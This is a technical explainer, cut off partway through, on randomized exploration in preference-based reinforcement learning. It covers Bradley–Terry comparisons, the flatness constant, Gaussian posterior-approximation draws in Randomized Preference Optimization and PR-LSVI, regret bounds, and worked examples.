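# Randomized exploration with approximate posteriors in learning from preferences

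## Learning a reward from comparisons and exploring by random draws

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains an agent from comparisons. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent receives a numerical reward after each action and looks for a policy (a rule that maps each situation to an action) with a high total reward. Many tasks have no such reward, and designers who write one by hand often get it wrong. Most people find it easier to pick the better of two attempts. So a judge compares pairs of attempts, and the agent infers a reward function from the answers and trains on it. Engineers have used this approach in robotics and, under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to fine-tune large language models.

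The judge can compare only the behaviour that the agent produces. An agent that always produces what it currently rates highest may never discover something better, while one that behaves at random wastes the judge's time. Thompson sampling, a method from 1933, addresses this by drawing a reward function at random, with probability proportional to its plausibility given the evidence, and acting as though it were true. With comparison data, exact draws are infeasible in all but tiny problems, so practical methods use approximations that need less computation.

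### One round of learning

*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) describes the usual loop. In each round t, the agent picks two policies and runs each once. Each run produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions in one episode. The judge compares the two trajectories and returns 1 if it prefers the first or 0 if it prefers the second. The agent adds the answer to its data. It may also skip the question in some rounds so that the judge has fewer comparisons to make.

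To learn from the bit, the agent needs a model of how the judge answers. The standard choice is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of winning depends on the difference in total reward:

P(τ beats τ′) = σ(r(τ) − r(τ′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

Two trajectories with equal reward each win half the time. A trajectory whose reward is higher by 1 wins 73% of comparisons, and one whose reward is higher by 3 wins 95%. The win probability depends only on the difference in reward, so comparisons cannot reveal a constant added to every trajectory's reward.

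The answers also concern whole trajectories, not single steps. Wu and Sun (2023), in *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*, give the example of a two-step trajectory with total reward 1. The steps may be worth 1 and 0, or 0.5 each, and the total does not determine which. Algorithms that need to observe a reward at every step therefore cannot be applied directly.

Most of the theory assumes a linear reward. Each state-action pair has a known vector of d features, φ(τ) is the sum of these vectors along the trajectory (later steps may count for less), and the reward is r(τ) = ⟨θ, φ(τ)⟩ for an unknown vector θ. For example, φ(τ) can simply count the visits to each state-action pair. The agent then learns from the feature difference x = φ(τ) − φ(τ′), and the first trajectory wins with probability σ(⟨θ, x⟩).

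The agent estimates θ by maximum likelihood: it looks for the value that makes the judge's past answers y most probable, which means minimizing

L(θ) = − Σ [ y log σ(⟨θ, x⟩) + (1 − y) log σ(−⟨θ, x⟩) ]

over all past comparisons. This is logistic regression, a convex problem that standard software solves quickly. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues also cap the length of θ, and for good reason: if one side had won every comparison, the likelihood would go on rising as θ went to infinity.

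Suppose the reward has one parameter, θ, and trajectory A has one unit more of the only feature than trajectory B, so x = 1. The judge has compared them ten times and preferred A seven times. The likelihood peaks where σ(θ) = 0.7, at θ = ln(7/3), about 0.85.

Besides the estimate, the agent keeps a record of which directions it has tested. This is the design matrix,

V_t = λI + Σ x xᵀ,

where the sum runs over the feature differences of past rounds, I is the identity matrix and λ is a small positive number. In the example, with λ = 1, V is 1 + 10 = 11. Suppose the reward had a second feature on which A and B never differed. V would then be diagonal with entries 11 and 1, and the natural measure of remaining uncertainty along a direction x, the norm √(xᵀV⁻¹x), would be 0.30 for the first feature and 1 for the second. V depends on the questions only. A surprising answer and a predictable one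 change it by the same amount.

The usual yardstick is regret. Write V(π) for the value of policy π, its expected total reward under the true θ. Regret after T rounds is

Σ [ (V(best) − V(π_t)) + (V(best) − V(π′_t)) ],

with both compared policies counted, because the agent had to run both. Wu and Sun use this sum, while Schlaginhaufen and colleagues halve it, so a bound of one kind converts to the other by a factor of two. If regret grows like √T, the average loss per round shrinks to nothing; if it grows in proportion to T, the agent has stopped improving while still falling short.

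The choice of the second policy matters because an agent that runs the same policy twice gets two nearly identical trajectories once that policy has become almost deterministic. It then incurs full regret for both and learns almost nothing from the comparison, since x is close to zero. Wu and Sun instead compare the current policy with the one from the previous round, as do Schlaginhaufen and colleagues in their basic algorithm. This also simplifies the analysis, because the losses of the second policy are those of the first shifted by one round, so a bound on one series also bounds the other.

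### Near-certain answers and the flatness constant

Comparisons carry most information when the outcome is open. If A beats B 99.99% of the time, another win for A tells the agent almost nothing about how far ahead A is. In the Bradley–Terry model this shows up as the flatness of σ far from zero. Its slope is

σ′(z) = σ(z)(1 − σ(z)) = 1 / (2 + exp(z) + exp(−z)),

which is 1/4 at z = 0 and falls off exponentially on both sides. The flatness constant κ (kappa) is one over the smallest slope on the range of possible reward differences. If each trajectory has a reward between 0 and H, the differences lie between −H and H, the slope is smallest at the two ends, and so

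κ = 2 + exp(H) + exp(−H),

the value that Wu and Sun give for the logistic link.

| H | κ | Chance that the better trajectory wins at gap H | Comparisons per upset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1 | 73% | 3.7 |
| 5 | 150 | 99.3% | 149 |
| 10 | 22,000 | 99.995% | 22,000 |

Rescaling all rewards into the range from 0 to 1 keeps κ near 5, but under the Bradley–Terry model it means assuming that the judge would prefer the worst trajectory to the best one 27% of the time. Some judges are that noisy, but one who marks arithmetic is not.

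κ enters the theory when a proof passes from win probabilities, which the agent observes, to rewards, which it needs. An error in the reward is roughly the error in the win probability divided by the slope, so in the worst case the conversion multiplies the error by κ. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues get by with a square root. They show that, with high probability and in every round, the true θ lies in an ellipsoid around the estimate whose shape comes from V_t and whose squared radius β_t² grows like κ d log t. So κ says how far V can overstate what the agent knows: each comparison adds x xᵀ to V in full, while the information it really contributes is smaller by a factor between 4 and κ.

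Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, argue that the exponential reflects a real weakness of the algorithms, not just an artefact of the proofs, and that choosing better opponents can fix it. Suppose the rewards of two responses differ by 1, and each response is compared with an opponent whose reward is 9 below the weaker one and 10 below the stronger. The two responses win 99.988% and 99.995% of the time, and telling these rates apart takes an enormous number of comparisons. If the two are compared directly, the stronger wins 73% of the time, so far fewer comparisons are needed to tell which is better.

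Several earlier methods drew the second response from a fixed reference model, which corresponds to the hopeless opponent in this example. Chen and colleagues prove that if a response's reward is at most one unit higher than its opponent's, its reward shortfall against the best response is at most 20R times its shortfall in win probability, where R is the range of rewards. The earlier factor was exponential in R. Their algorithm, SE-POPO, replaces the opponent at intervals with the latest good policy, and the amount of data it needs grows polynomially with R. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a line of work that also measures regret in win probabilities to avoid the exponential factor. These methods explore by adding a bonus to the training objective. The bounds for random draws proved by Wu and Sun and by Schlaginhaufen and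 colleagues still contain κ.

### Thompson sampling and the missing posterior

A greedy agent fits one reward and acts on it. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the problem with an example of three actions. The agent has tried the first two a thousand times each and estimates their success rates at 0.6 and 0.4. It has tried the third only a few times and also estimates its rate at 0.4, but with great uncertainty. The greedy agent always picks the first action, so it never learns whether the third is better. An agent that sometimes acts at random tries the second as often as the third, although the second is almost certainly worse than the first.

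Thompson sampling draws a success rate for each action from the posterior, the probability distribution over the unknowns given the data, and picks the action with the highest draw. It therefore picks each action with the posterior probability that the action is best, which is about 0.82, 0 and 0.18 for the three actions.

For comparisons the recipe is the same with θ in place of the success rates: draw θ from the posterior, find the best policy for that θ, run it. By Bayes' rule the posterior density is proportional to the prior density times one factor σ(±⟨θ, x⟩) for each past comparison, with a plus for a win and a minus for a loss. Give the one-parameter example a standard normal prior, N(0,1). Its posterior is then proportional to

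exp(−θ²/2) · σ(θ)⁷ · σ(−θ)³.

Setting the derivative of the logarithm to zero gives θ = 7 − 10σ(θ), whose solution is about 0.58. The prior has pulled the estimate down from 0.85. The curvature of the log density there is 1 + 10 × 0.64 × 0.36, or about 3.3, so the posterior has a width of 1/√3.3, or about 0.55. Numerical integration gives a mean of 0.61, a standard deviation of 0.56 and a 14% chance that θ is negative. A Thompson sampler would therefore still choose B, which lost seven of the ten comparisons, in about one round out of seven.

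A grid of twenty points is enough for that integral with one parameter, but with ten parameters the same grid has 20¹⁰ points, about ten trillion. Simpler problems avoid the integral by using a conjugate prior, which keeps the posterior in the same family. For example, when each answer is a success or failure of one action, the agent can start from a beta distribution. A success adds 1 to one of its two parameters, a failure adds 1 to the other, and drawing from it is easy. That shortcut is missing here.

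The logistic likelihood has no such conjugate prior. The one-parameter example avoided this problem by putting the beta prior on the win probability, which worked because every comparison had x = 1. When the feature differences vary, each comparison contributes a factor of a different shape, so the posterior is a product with one factor for every comparison in the history. If the reward is a neural network, the unknowns are its weights and the posterior density has more than one peak, so nobody has a tractable way to draw from it exactly.

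Russo and colleagues study a problem of this type, in which a service recommends routes and the driver reports only whether the route was good. The probability of a good report is a logistic function of total travel time. Gibbs sampling, which redraws one parameter at a time, gave them a close approximation to a posterior draw in well under a minute. That was still too slow for thousands of simulated runs, so they used two faster methods. The Laplace approximation samples from a normal distribution with the same mode and curvature as the posterior (in the one-parameter example, mean 0.58 and standard deviation 0.55). The bootstrap refits the model to randomly resampled data. Regret vanished over time with both. They also describe Langevin sampling, a noisy form of gradient ascent on the log density.

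Wu and Sun prove a regret guarantee for exact posterior draws under general reward and dynamics models, but they identify computing the posterior as the bottleneck in their algorithm.

### Why the agent does not simply add a bonus

Thompson sampling has an established rival, optimism. An optimistic agent scores each policy by its estimated value plus a bonus for uncertainty, and runs the policy with the highest score. For comparisons the score of a policy π against an opponent π′ is

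⟨θ̂, φ(π)⟩ + β_t · √(zᵀ V_t⁻¹ z), with z = φ(π) − φ(π′),

where θ̂ is the fitted parameter and φ(π) the expected features of a policy. *Dueling RL* (2021) bounds regret through exactly such norms of differences in expected features. Statistically this works well. The trouble lies in finding the policy with the highest score.

Planning algorithms for sequential problems use dynamic programming, which starts from the last step, finds the best action in each state, and works backwards. This is valid because the total reward is a sum over steps, so the best continuation from a state does not depend on how the agent got there. The bonus is not a sum over steps, so this property no longer holds. Suppose there are two steps, at each of which the agent can move a feature by +1 or −1, and the bonus is the absolute value of the sum. The agent earns a bonus of 2 by making the same move twice and 0 otherwise.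 The best second move therefore depends on the first, which the state does not record.

With a single feature, the agent can handle the bonus by planning twice, once for the largest sum and once for the smallest. In d dimensions, the bonus is the largest value of ⟨u, z⟩ over all vectors u in an ellipsoid, and each u gives a separate planning problem.

Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020) made the general point in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, for agents that receive one score per trajectory. The norm is a convex function of how often the policy visits each state and action, so the optimistic agent has to maximize a convex function, which is NP-hard in general, even if the agent knows the dynamics. This result applies to the class of such problems, and Efroni and colleagues do not prove that every instance from reinforcement learning is hard. Wu and Sun are more cautious,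 writing that it is unclear how to carry out the step for methods that maximize the norm over pairs of policies.

The optimistic agent searches for the best combination of a policy and a plausible θ. The Thompson sampler avoids this search by drawing one θ at random, which leaves an ordinary planning problem with a reward at each step. In the setting of Efroni and colleagues, however, its proven regret bound is larger by a factor of the square root of the number of state-action pairs, which is ten when there are a hundred pairs.

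### An early method for small problems

In *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Novoseller, Wei and colleagues (2019) present what they believe is the first algorithm of this type with a regret guarantee. In each round, it makes two independent draws, each containing transition probabilities and a reward for every state-action pair. It computes the best policy for each draw, runs both policies, and asks the judge to compare the results. A conjugate prior is available for the transitions because the agent observes every move.

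Novoseller and colleagues model the rewards with a straight line instead of the logistic curve, so the chance of winning is one half plus the difference in reward. They code a win as +1/2 and a loss as −1/2, fit the rewards by regularized linear regression on the feature differences, and draw from a normal distribution centered on the fit, with a covariance proportional to the inverse of the design matrix. With λ = 1, the fit to the ten comparisons in the one-parameter example is 2/11, or about 0.18, which gives a predicted win rate of 68%.

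Their analysis tracks the ratio of the squared expected loss in a round to the information that round yields about the optimal policy. With S states, A actions and T total steps, they derive a regret of S√(2AT log A), averaged over the prior. The result is asymptotic because the argument requires the estimates of the dynamics to have converged, so it gives no figure for any finite number of rounds.

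The experiments are also small. They use a six-state chain called RiverSwim, random environments with ten states and five actions, and a car that must rock its way out of a valley, with its state reduced to a grid of ten positions by ten velocities. Dueling Posterior Sampling clearly beat an earlier preference-based method and came close to a Thompson sampler that received the true numerical rewards. It did so with logistic judges as well as linear ones, so the linear assumption did little harm at this scale. In RiverSwim, most variants did better with a somewhat noisy judge than with a nearly perfect one, which made it harder for the agent to leave a safe but poor policy.

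The linear link is the restrictive assumption. It holds only if no difference in reward exceeds one half. Its slope is also the same everywhere, so it omits the flattening at near-certain comparisons that makes κ large.

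## Drawing the reward from a Gaussian around the fitted estimate

Dueling Posterior Sampling draws from a normal distribution around a linear fit. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues keep the normal distribution but centre it on the logistic fit, so that the model can represent near-certain comparisons. Their algorithm, Randomized Preference Optimization, repeats five steps:

1. Fit θ̂_t by maximum likelihood to all comparisons so far, with a cap on the length of θ.
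2. Draw θ̃_t from the normal distribution with mean θ̂_t and covariance β_t² V_t⁻¹.
3. Plan for the drawn reward: run an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm with reward ⟨θ̃_t, φ(s, a)⟩ at each step, and call the result π_t.
4. Run π_t and the previous round's policy π_{t−1} once each, and show the two trajectories to the judge.
5. Add the answer to the data and x xᵀ to the design matrix.

Step 2 takes very little computation. The agent multiplies d independent standard normal numbers by β_t V_t^(−1/2) and adds the result to the fit. Nearly all the computation is in the planner, which can be any algorithm that, with high probability, returns a policy within a chosen tolerance of the best one for the drawn reward. The proof sets the tolerance to 1/√T. The planner also handles unknown dynamics, whereas Wu and Sun handle them inside their algorithm by adding noise to value estimates. Planners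 with such a guarantee exist for small tabular problems and for problems with linear dynamics. In robotics one would use something like proximal policy optimization (PPO), which improves a neural-network policy in small steps, and would have to assume the guarantee holds. Regret counts only the two runs in step 4, so the theory excludes the planner's own practice in the environment.

### The width of the draw

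The width β_t is the radius of the ellipsoid around the fit that contains the true parameter θ* in every round with probability at least 1 − q. In the norm ‖z‖_V = √(zᵀ V_t z), this confidence set has the squared radius

β_t² = κ [ log(1/q) + d · log max(e, 4e·b·ℓ·(t − 1)/d) ] + 4λb².

Here b is the cap on the length of θ, and ℓ is the greatest length of a trajectory's feature vector. A known bound on likelihood ratios implies that θ* cannot fit the data much worse than θ̂_t, and the bracket is the largest likely gap between their losses. Apart from the λ term, the training loss has curvature of at least V_t/κ, so a small gap in loss implies a small distance between θ* and θ̂_t.

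A two-dimensional example shows the effect of these widths. Three policies A, B and C produce trajectories with features (1, 0), (0, 0) and (0, 1). The judge has compared A with B 99 times, preferring A 72 times, and has never compared C with either. With λ = 1, the design matrix is diagonal with entries 100 and 1. The fitted θ₁ is ln(72/27), or 0.98. The data do not depend on θ₂, so a small penalty on the size of θ sets the fitted θ₂ to zero.

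The drawn θ₁ then has mean 0.98 and standard deviation β/10, and the drawn θ₂ has mean 0 and standard deviation β. The agent runs C if the drawn θ₂ exceeds both zero and the drawn θ₁.

| β | Spread of θ₁ | Spread of θ₂ | Runs A | Runs B | Runs C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 1 | 84% | 0% | 16% |
| 4.6 | 0.46 | 4.6 | 58% | 0.8% | 42% |
| 13 | 1.3 | 13 | 42% | 11% | 46% |

A width of 1 comes close to Thompson sampling. With a standard normal prior on each parameter, the exact posterior has a spread of about 0.22 on θ₁ and 1 on θ₂, and Thompson sampling from it would run C in 18% of rounds. The Gaussian is too narrow along the tested direction because V overestimates the information in these comparisons, here by a factor of about five.

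The middle row uses the formula from Schlaginhaufen and colleagues' experiments, β_t = 0.01 + max(1, log t), at round 100. The last row uses the confidence radius, with b = ℓ = 1 (which makes κ about 9.5) and q = 0.01. With this radius, the agent draws θ₂ with a spread of 13, although the cap keeps the true value between −1 and 1. (The Taylor expansion in their proof seems to drop a factor of one half; restoring it would give a spread of 18.) The agent runs B in one round out of nine, although B has lost 72 of 99 comparisons.

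Testing C narrows the spread whatever the value of β, but how fast this changes behaviour depends on β. Suppose C is compared with A ten times and loses seven. The spread of the difference between them falls from about β to 0.30β, and the fitted gap is 0.85 in A's favour. With β = 1, the chance that a draw ranks C above A drops from 16% to about one in 400. With β = 13, the chance is still 41%, and if the fitted gap stays the same, it takes close to 800 comparisons between A and C to bring it down to 5%.

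### Optimistic draws with constant probability

The proof uses such a wide distribution because it relies on optimistic draws. Write

Δ_t(θ) = max over π of ⟨θ, φ(π) − φ(π_{t−1})⟩

for the largest gain over the comparison policy that any policy could achieve if θ were the true parameter. The loss of π_t in one round is then at most

[Δ_t(θ*) − Δ_t(θ̃_t)] + ⟨θ̃_t − θ*, φ(π_t) − φ(π_{t−1})⟩

plus the planner's error. The bracket is the pessimism term, which is positive when the draw promises less than the truth would deliver. The inner product is the estimation term, which measures how wrong the draw is about the two policies that the agent actually ran.

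The estimation term is easy to bound for any reasonable way of choosing policies. It is at most the distance between the drawn reward parameter and the true one, measured in the V_t norm, times the uncertainty √(zᵀV_t⁻¹z) of the policies' feature difference z. Each comparison along an uncertain direction shrinks the uncertainty there, so these uncertainties sum to at most about √(dT) over T rounds, up to logarithms. The judge sees sampled trajectories rather than the policies' average features, but a standard inequality for sums of random variables relates the two sums of uncertainties up to a constant.

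An exact posterior would help with the pessimism term. If θ* were drawn from the prior, then θ* and a posterior draw would have the same distribution given the data, and the term would average to zero. This property doesn't hold for draws from a Gaussian around a fitted estimate, or even for exact posterior draws if θ* is fixed rather than random.

Abeille and Lazaric (2016), in *Linear Thompson Sampling Revisited*, avoid this problem for linear bandits, in which the agent repeatedly picks one action with known features and observes a noisy numerical reward that is linear in those features. They show that Thompson sampling works whenever its draws satisfy two conditions, even if the draws don't come from a posterior. Each draw has the form θ̂_t + β_t V_t^(−1/2) η, where η is random noise. First, for every unit vector u, the probability that ⟨u, η⟩ is at least 1 must exceed some positive constant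 p. Second, the length of η must, with high probability, be at most about √d, up to logarithmic factors. Standard normal noise and a uniform draw from a ball of radius √d both satisfy these conditions.

The first condition makes optimistic draws frequent, by a geometric argument that Schlaginhaufen and colleagues extend to comparisons. In the coordinates of η, the confidence set is the unit ball. Δ_t is convex because it is a maximum of linear functions of θ, so it reaches its largest value over the ball at some point z on the surface. Its slope at z points straight outward, since otherwise another point of the ball would give a higher value. A convex function never falls below its tangents, so beyond the plane that touches the ball at z, Δ_t is at least as large as it is at z. Since θ* lies in the confidence set, every draw beyond that plane is optimistic. A standard normal η lands there,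 meaning ⟨z, η⟩ ≥ 1, with probability 0.16 in any number of dimensions. Both papers use the cruder lower bound p = 1/(4√(eπ)), about 0.086.

It remains to show that an optimistic draw about one time in six is enough. If the current draw is pessimistic, an optimistic draw from the same distribution would have given an estimated gain at least as large as the true gain, so the pessimism term is at most the difference between the two draws' estimated gains. That difference is at most the distance between the draws times the uncertainty of the policy that the optimistic draw would have selected. The agent did not run that policy this time, but it had a chance of at least p of doing so. The average uncertainty of the policies it runs is therefore at least p times the average over optimistic draws. So the pessimism term is at most 1/p times a quantity that the agent's own comparisons keep reducing.

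The argument also covers rounds in which the agent runs the same policy as before and learns nothing. If nearly all draws lead to that policy, then optimistic draws do too, which means no other policy is noticeably better under any plausible reward.

With probability at least 1 − q, the resulting regret is of order

√(κ d³ T log³(dT/q)).

The d³ under the root comes from three factors of √d, one each from the confidence radius β_T, the length of the noise vector, and the sum of the uncertainties. An optimistic algorithm avoids the factor from the noise, so with numerical rewards its regret grows like d√T instead of d^(3/2)√T.

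The constants are so large that, for the two-feature example with a 5% failure probability, the explicit bound in the proof falls below the largest loss the agent could incur only after more than ten billion rounds. The theorem is informative about how regret scales with κ, d and T, but it can't be used to predict regret for any realistic number of comparisons.

### Why the comparison policy must not depend on the current noise

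The geometric argument fixes the point z before the agent draws η, so Δ_t, including its comparison policy, must also be fixed before the draw. If that policy changed with the draw, the peak of Δ_t would move with the noise and the probability of 0.16 would no longer apply.

In the extreme case, the agent compares the drawn policy with itself. Then Δ_t(θ̃_t) is always zero, because the drawn policy is optimal for θ̃_t, while Δ_t(θ*) is that policy's true shortfall. A draw is therefore optimistic only if its policy is optimal under θ*.

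The previous round's policy avoids this problem because it depends only on earlier noise and earlier answers. A policy planned for a second, independent draw also works, because we can hold it fixed while considering the first. The best policy for the current fit works too.

### What the extra width costs

Drawing from inside the confidence set rarely produces optimism in high dimensions, even though θ* lies there. A point drawn uniformly from the unit ball in d dimensions has a component of only about 1/√d in any given direction, and the argument above requires a component of 1 in one particular direction. Normal noise with unit standard deviation in every direction does reach that far, but its length is about √d, so a typical draw lies about √d radii from the fitted estimate. For numerical rewards, the posterior is narrower than the confidence set by a factor of about √d, so this noise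 amounts to sampling from the posterior with its variance multiplied by about d.

Hamidi and Bayati (2020), in *On Worst-case Regret of Linear Thompson Sampling*, show that an agent in a linear bandit cannot in general skip inflating the spread of the draw. In their introductory example, an adversary who knows the error vector θ* − θ̂ offers the agent two options. One is to do nothing, which is worth zero. The other has features aligned with the error, and its true value is as far above zero as its fitted value is below. An uninflated draw differs from the fit by about the length of the error, but in a random direction. To choose the better option, the agent needs a draw that moves at least half the error's length in the direction of the error, which is √d/2 standard deviations. With d = 100 this is five standard deviations, which happens about once in 3.5 million rounds. Doing nothing produces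 no information, so the next round is the same. If the agent multiplies the spread by √d, half a standard deviation is enough, and it chooses correctly in 31% of rounds.

Their formal examples set the options in advance, so they don't need an adversary who reacts to the agent. A mismatch between the assumed and the true prior or noise is enough to cause regret proportional to T for a number of rounds exponential in d, even if the observations are less noisy than the agent assumes. The examples use numerical rewards, but the mismatch and the option of doing nothing both seem likely to arise with comparisons too. A normal distribution around a logistic fit does not match the true posterior, and comparing two identical policies is the counterpart of doing nothing.

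Inflating the variance can also increase regret. *Posterior Tempering Explains Variance Inflation in Linear and Generalized Linear Thompson Sampling* (Jaiswal, Pati and Bhattacharya, 2026) analyses an agent that widens the posterior by raising the likelihood to a power α below 1 before computing it. For α proportional to 1/d, the paper proves the usual upper bound on regret, of order d^(3/2)√T up to a logarithm, and a lower bound of order d^(3/2)√T. At that width, a tighter proof therefore could not remove the extra factor of √d.

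Both results concern the worst case, and several authors have looked for conditions that remove the loss. Hamidi and Bayati prove that a slightly modified algorithm needs only a constant inflation, up to logarithms, if the best options are diverse enough. Abeille, Janz and Pike-Burke (2025), in *When and why randomised exploration works (in linear bandits)*, prove regret of order d√T, up to a logarithm, without any inflation when the action set is smooth and strongly convex, like a ball. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues note that these assumptions do not carry over directly to their setting. In a problem with finitely many states and actions, the feature vectors that policies can achieve form a polytope, which has corners and flat faces.

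Changing the noise has given mixed results. Kitamura, Liu and Szepesvári (2026), in *Randomized Exploration for Linear Bandits via Absolute Perturbations*, plan once with the noise and once with its negative, then keep the better plan. This makes the agent optimistic on average and shortens the proof, but the bound is still of order d^(3/2)√T. They attribute the extra factor of √d to the agent choosing its action after seeing the noise. The average bonus equals the optimistic agent's bonus for an action fixed beforehand, but the agent instead picks the action that looks best under that particular noise. Yi and Oh, in *Exploration via Feature Perturbation in Contextual Bandits*, add noise to the features instead of the parameters and obtain a worst-case regret of order d√T, including for logistic rewards. Their result is for contextual bandits, where the agent chooses once and sees the outcome,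 and may not extend to planning over many steps.

Abeille and Lazaric suspect that the inflation is stronger than necessary in most problems. They observe that some pessimistic draws select actions as informative as those that optimistic draws select, so counting only the optimistic draws understates how much the agent explores. This may explain why narrower draws do well in practice.

### Exploring without regard to reward

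When only the quality of the final policy matters, Schlaginhaufen and colleagues centre the Gaussian at zero, so that θ̃_t reflects only the uncertainty. The agent plans for a random reward that is large along untested directions and small along tested ones. At the end, it averages the fitted parameters from all rounds and plans once for the average.

In the example with design matrix entries 100 and 1, this agent runs C in 48% of rounds, A in 27% and B in 25%. These shares do not depend on β, because multiplying a reward by a positive constant leaves its best policy unchanged. With an exact planner, the width therefore does not affect the agent's choices, and the agent does not need to know κ.

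Regret can grow in proportion to T under this rule because the agent does not try to earn reward. But the final policy falls short of the best by at most order √(κd³/T), up to logarithmic factors. To come within g of the best value, the agent needs about κd³/g² rounds. An earlier method that also reduces the problem to ordinary reinforcement learning needs κ²d³/g². The theoretical improvement is therefore a factor of about κ, which is in the thousands once the reward gap reaches about 8.

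### Fewer questions and larger batches

The basic algorithm is awkward to use with human judges because it replans in every round, then waits for one answer, and many of its questions are uninformative. The second version collects trajectory pairs without labels while they would add little information, and sends questions to the judge in batches.

The agent measures information by the determinant of the design matrix, because the volume of the confidence set shrinks as one over the square root of that determinant. During a batch, the agent keeps the fit and the sampling distribution fixed and maintains a second matrix that counts every pair as if the judge had already compared it. When the determinant of this second matrix exceeds (1 + C) times its value at the start of the batch, the agent stops and selects its questions. Throughout the batch, the comparison policy is the best policy for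 the current fit.

To select the questions, the agent repeatedly adds the pair that raises the determinant most, and it may add the same pair more than once. It stops when the determinant reaches the value that labelling every collected pair once would give, or when it has as many questions as pairs. Suppose the design matrix is again diagonal with entries 100 and 1, C = 1, and the batch contains nine pairs that differ by (1, 0) and one that differs by (0, 1). Labelling all ten would raise the determinant from 100 to 109 × 2 = 218. Asking about the (0, 1) pair once raises it to 200, and asking again raises it to 300, so two questions replace ten. This saving requires the judge's answers to a repeated question to be independent, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, but a person who remembers the first answer will probably repeat it.

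The regret bound grows only by constant factors, including √(1 + C). The number of batches is at most about d log(T/d) / log(1 + C) if features have length at most 1 and λ is close to 1. With ten features, C = 1 and 10,000 rounds, this is about 100 batches averaging 100 pairs each, and several people can judge the pairs in a batch in parallel. The theory does not guarantee fewer questions in total. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues cite a lower bound showing that, in the worst case, any algorithm with regret of order √T needs a number of questions proportional to T, so the selection reduces the total only on favourable problems.

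### Experiments with a simulated cart

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues test the algorithms on one task from Nvidia's Isaac Lab simulator, in which a cart must keep a pole upright by moving left or right. The simulator's own reward function serves as the judge. Each run has 30 rounds and uses at most 150 comparisons. In each round, PPO takes 30 steps on the drawn reward, and the agent then compares five pairs of trajectories, each 150 steps long. They repeat every run with ten random seeds.

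The basic algorithm, the version with batches, and the version with both batches and selected questions all do about as well as PPO trained on the true reward. The version with batches and selected questions does best and needs markedly fewer questions. In the pure-exploration experiments, the policies perform poorly during training, as the theory predicts, but the final policies are again competitive. Training on the true reward uses about 4.9 million numerical rewards, far more feedback than 150 comparisons.

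The savings apply only to the judge's work. The 4.9 million simulated transitions come from 50 PPO steps of about 98,000 each. If the PPO steps in the preference experiments are the same size, 30 rounds of 30 steps use about 88 million transitions. That hardly matters in this simulator, where a whole run takes under three minutes on one graphics card, but it would matter a great deal on a physical robot.

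The runs also do little to test the theorem. They use the narrow formula for β_t, which rises from 1.01 to 3.4 over the 30 rounds and contains neither κ nor d. Even with κ at its minimum of 4, a single feature and a 5% failure probability, the confidence radius would be above 4.7 from the start. So the agent explored with less noise than the proof requires and still did well. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues do not report a run with the noise switched off, so it is unclear how much the random draws contributed. PPO policies are themselves random and change from round to round, so on a task this simple a greedy agent might also have seen enough variety to learn the reward. In pole balancing, the features that matter also come up in almost every trajectory. The randomization should matter most when the agent has to seek out a feature its current policy never reaches, like C in the example, and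 the experiments do not include such a case.

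## Adding noise to value estimates when the dynamics are unknown

Randomized Preference Optimization relies on its planner to handle unknown dynamics, whereas Wu and Sun's PR-LSVI (preference-based and randomized least-squares value iteration) learns them itself. PR-LSVI adds one kind of noise to the reward and another to its estimates of future reward. Wu and Sun say it was the first algorithm for preference feedback, even among those limited to finitely many states and actions, with both polynomial running time and sublinear worst-case regret.

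### Randomized least-squares value iteration

The noise on future reward comes from randomized least-squares value iteration (RLSVI). *Generalization and Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and Wen, 2014) introduced this method for agents that observe numerical rewards. Ordinary least-squares value iteration works backwards from the last step of the episode. At each step it fits the reward plus the value of the next state by linear regression on state-action features. RLSVI adds normal noise to each fit, with more noise in feature directions with little data, and then picks the action with the highest noisy value.

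Osband and colleagues use a chain of N states to show why this noise helps. The agent starts at the left end, has N − 1 steps, and earns a reward only if it moves right every time. An agent that explores by acting randomly moves right half the time, so with 20 states it needs more than 500,000 episodes on average to reach the end for the first time. Under RLSVI, a single noisy fit can put a high value on the far end. The backward pass carries that value to the start, and the agent heads right for the whole episode. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) adds that the usual alternative, an uncertainty bonus computed separately for each state, can waste a lot of data.

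Osband and colleagues bound the regret only for tabular problems and only on average over a prior. Zanette, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2019), in *Frequentist Regret Bounds for Randomized Least-Squares Value Iteration*, prove the first worst-case regret bound with linear features, for a modified version of the algorithm. PR-LSVI follows that version closely.

### One round of PR-LSVI

PR-LSVI assumes that the reward and the transition probabilities are linear in the known features, so that P(s′ | s, a) = ⟨φ(s, a), μ(s′)⟩ for some unknown μ. The expected value of the next state is then linear in φ(s, a), whatever values the agent assigns to states, so the agent can learn it by linear regression. Every problem with finitely many states and actions satisfies this assumption if each state-action pair has its own feature.

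The agent first fits θ̂ by maximum likelihood to the comparisons that the judge has answered, with a cap B on its length. It then draws

θ̃ ~ N(θ̂, s_r² V_t⁻¹),

as Randomized Preference Optimization does, and uses this draw at all H steps of the episode.

Next it estimates continuation values, meaning the expected reward after the current step. At the last step these are zero. For each earlier step h, going backwards, the agent computes

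w_h = M_h⁻¹ Σ φ(s_h, a_h) V̄_{h+1}(s_{h+1}), where M_h = λI + Σ φ(s_h, a_h) φ(s_h, a_h)ᵀ.

Both sums run over past rounds, and M_h records which features the agent has seen at step h. In a tabular problem, w_h is roughly the average value of the states that followed each state-action pair in the past. The regression target in RLSVI also includes the observed reward, but the target here can't because the agent never observes rewards.

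The agent then draws w̃_h from N(w_h, s_v² M_h⁻¹), with fresh noise at every step, and scores each action by

Q̄_h(s, a) = ⟨θ̃, φ(s, a)⟩ + ⟨w̃_h, φ(s, a)⟩.

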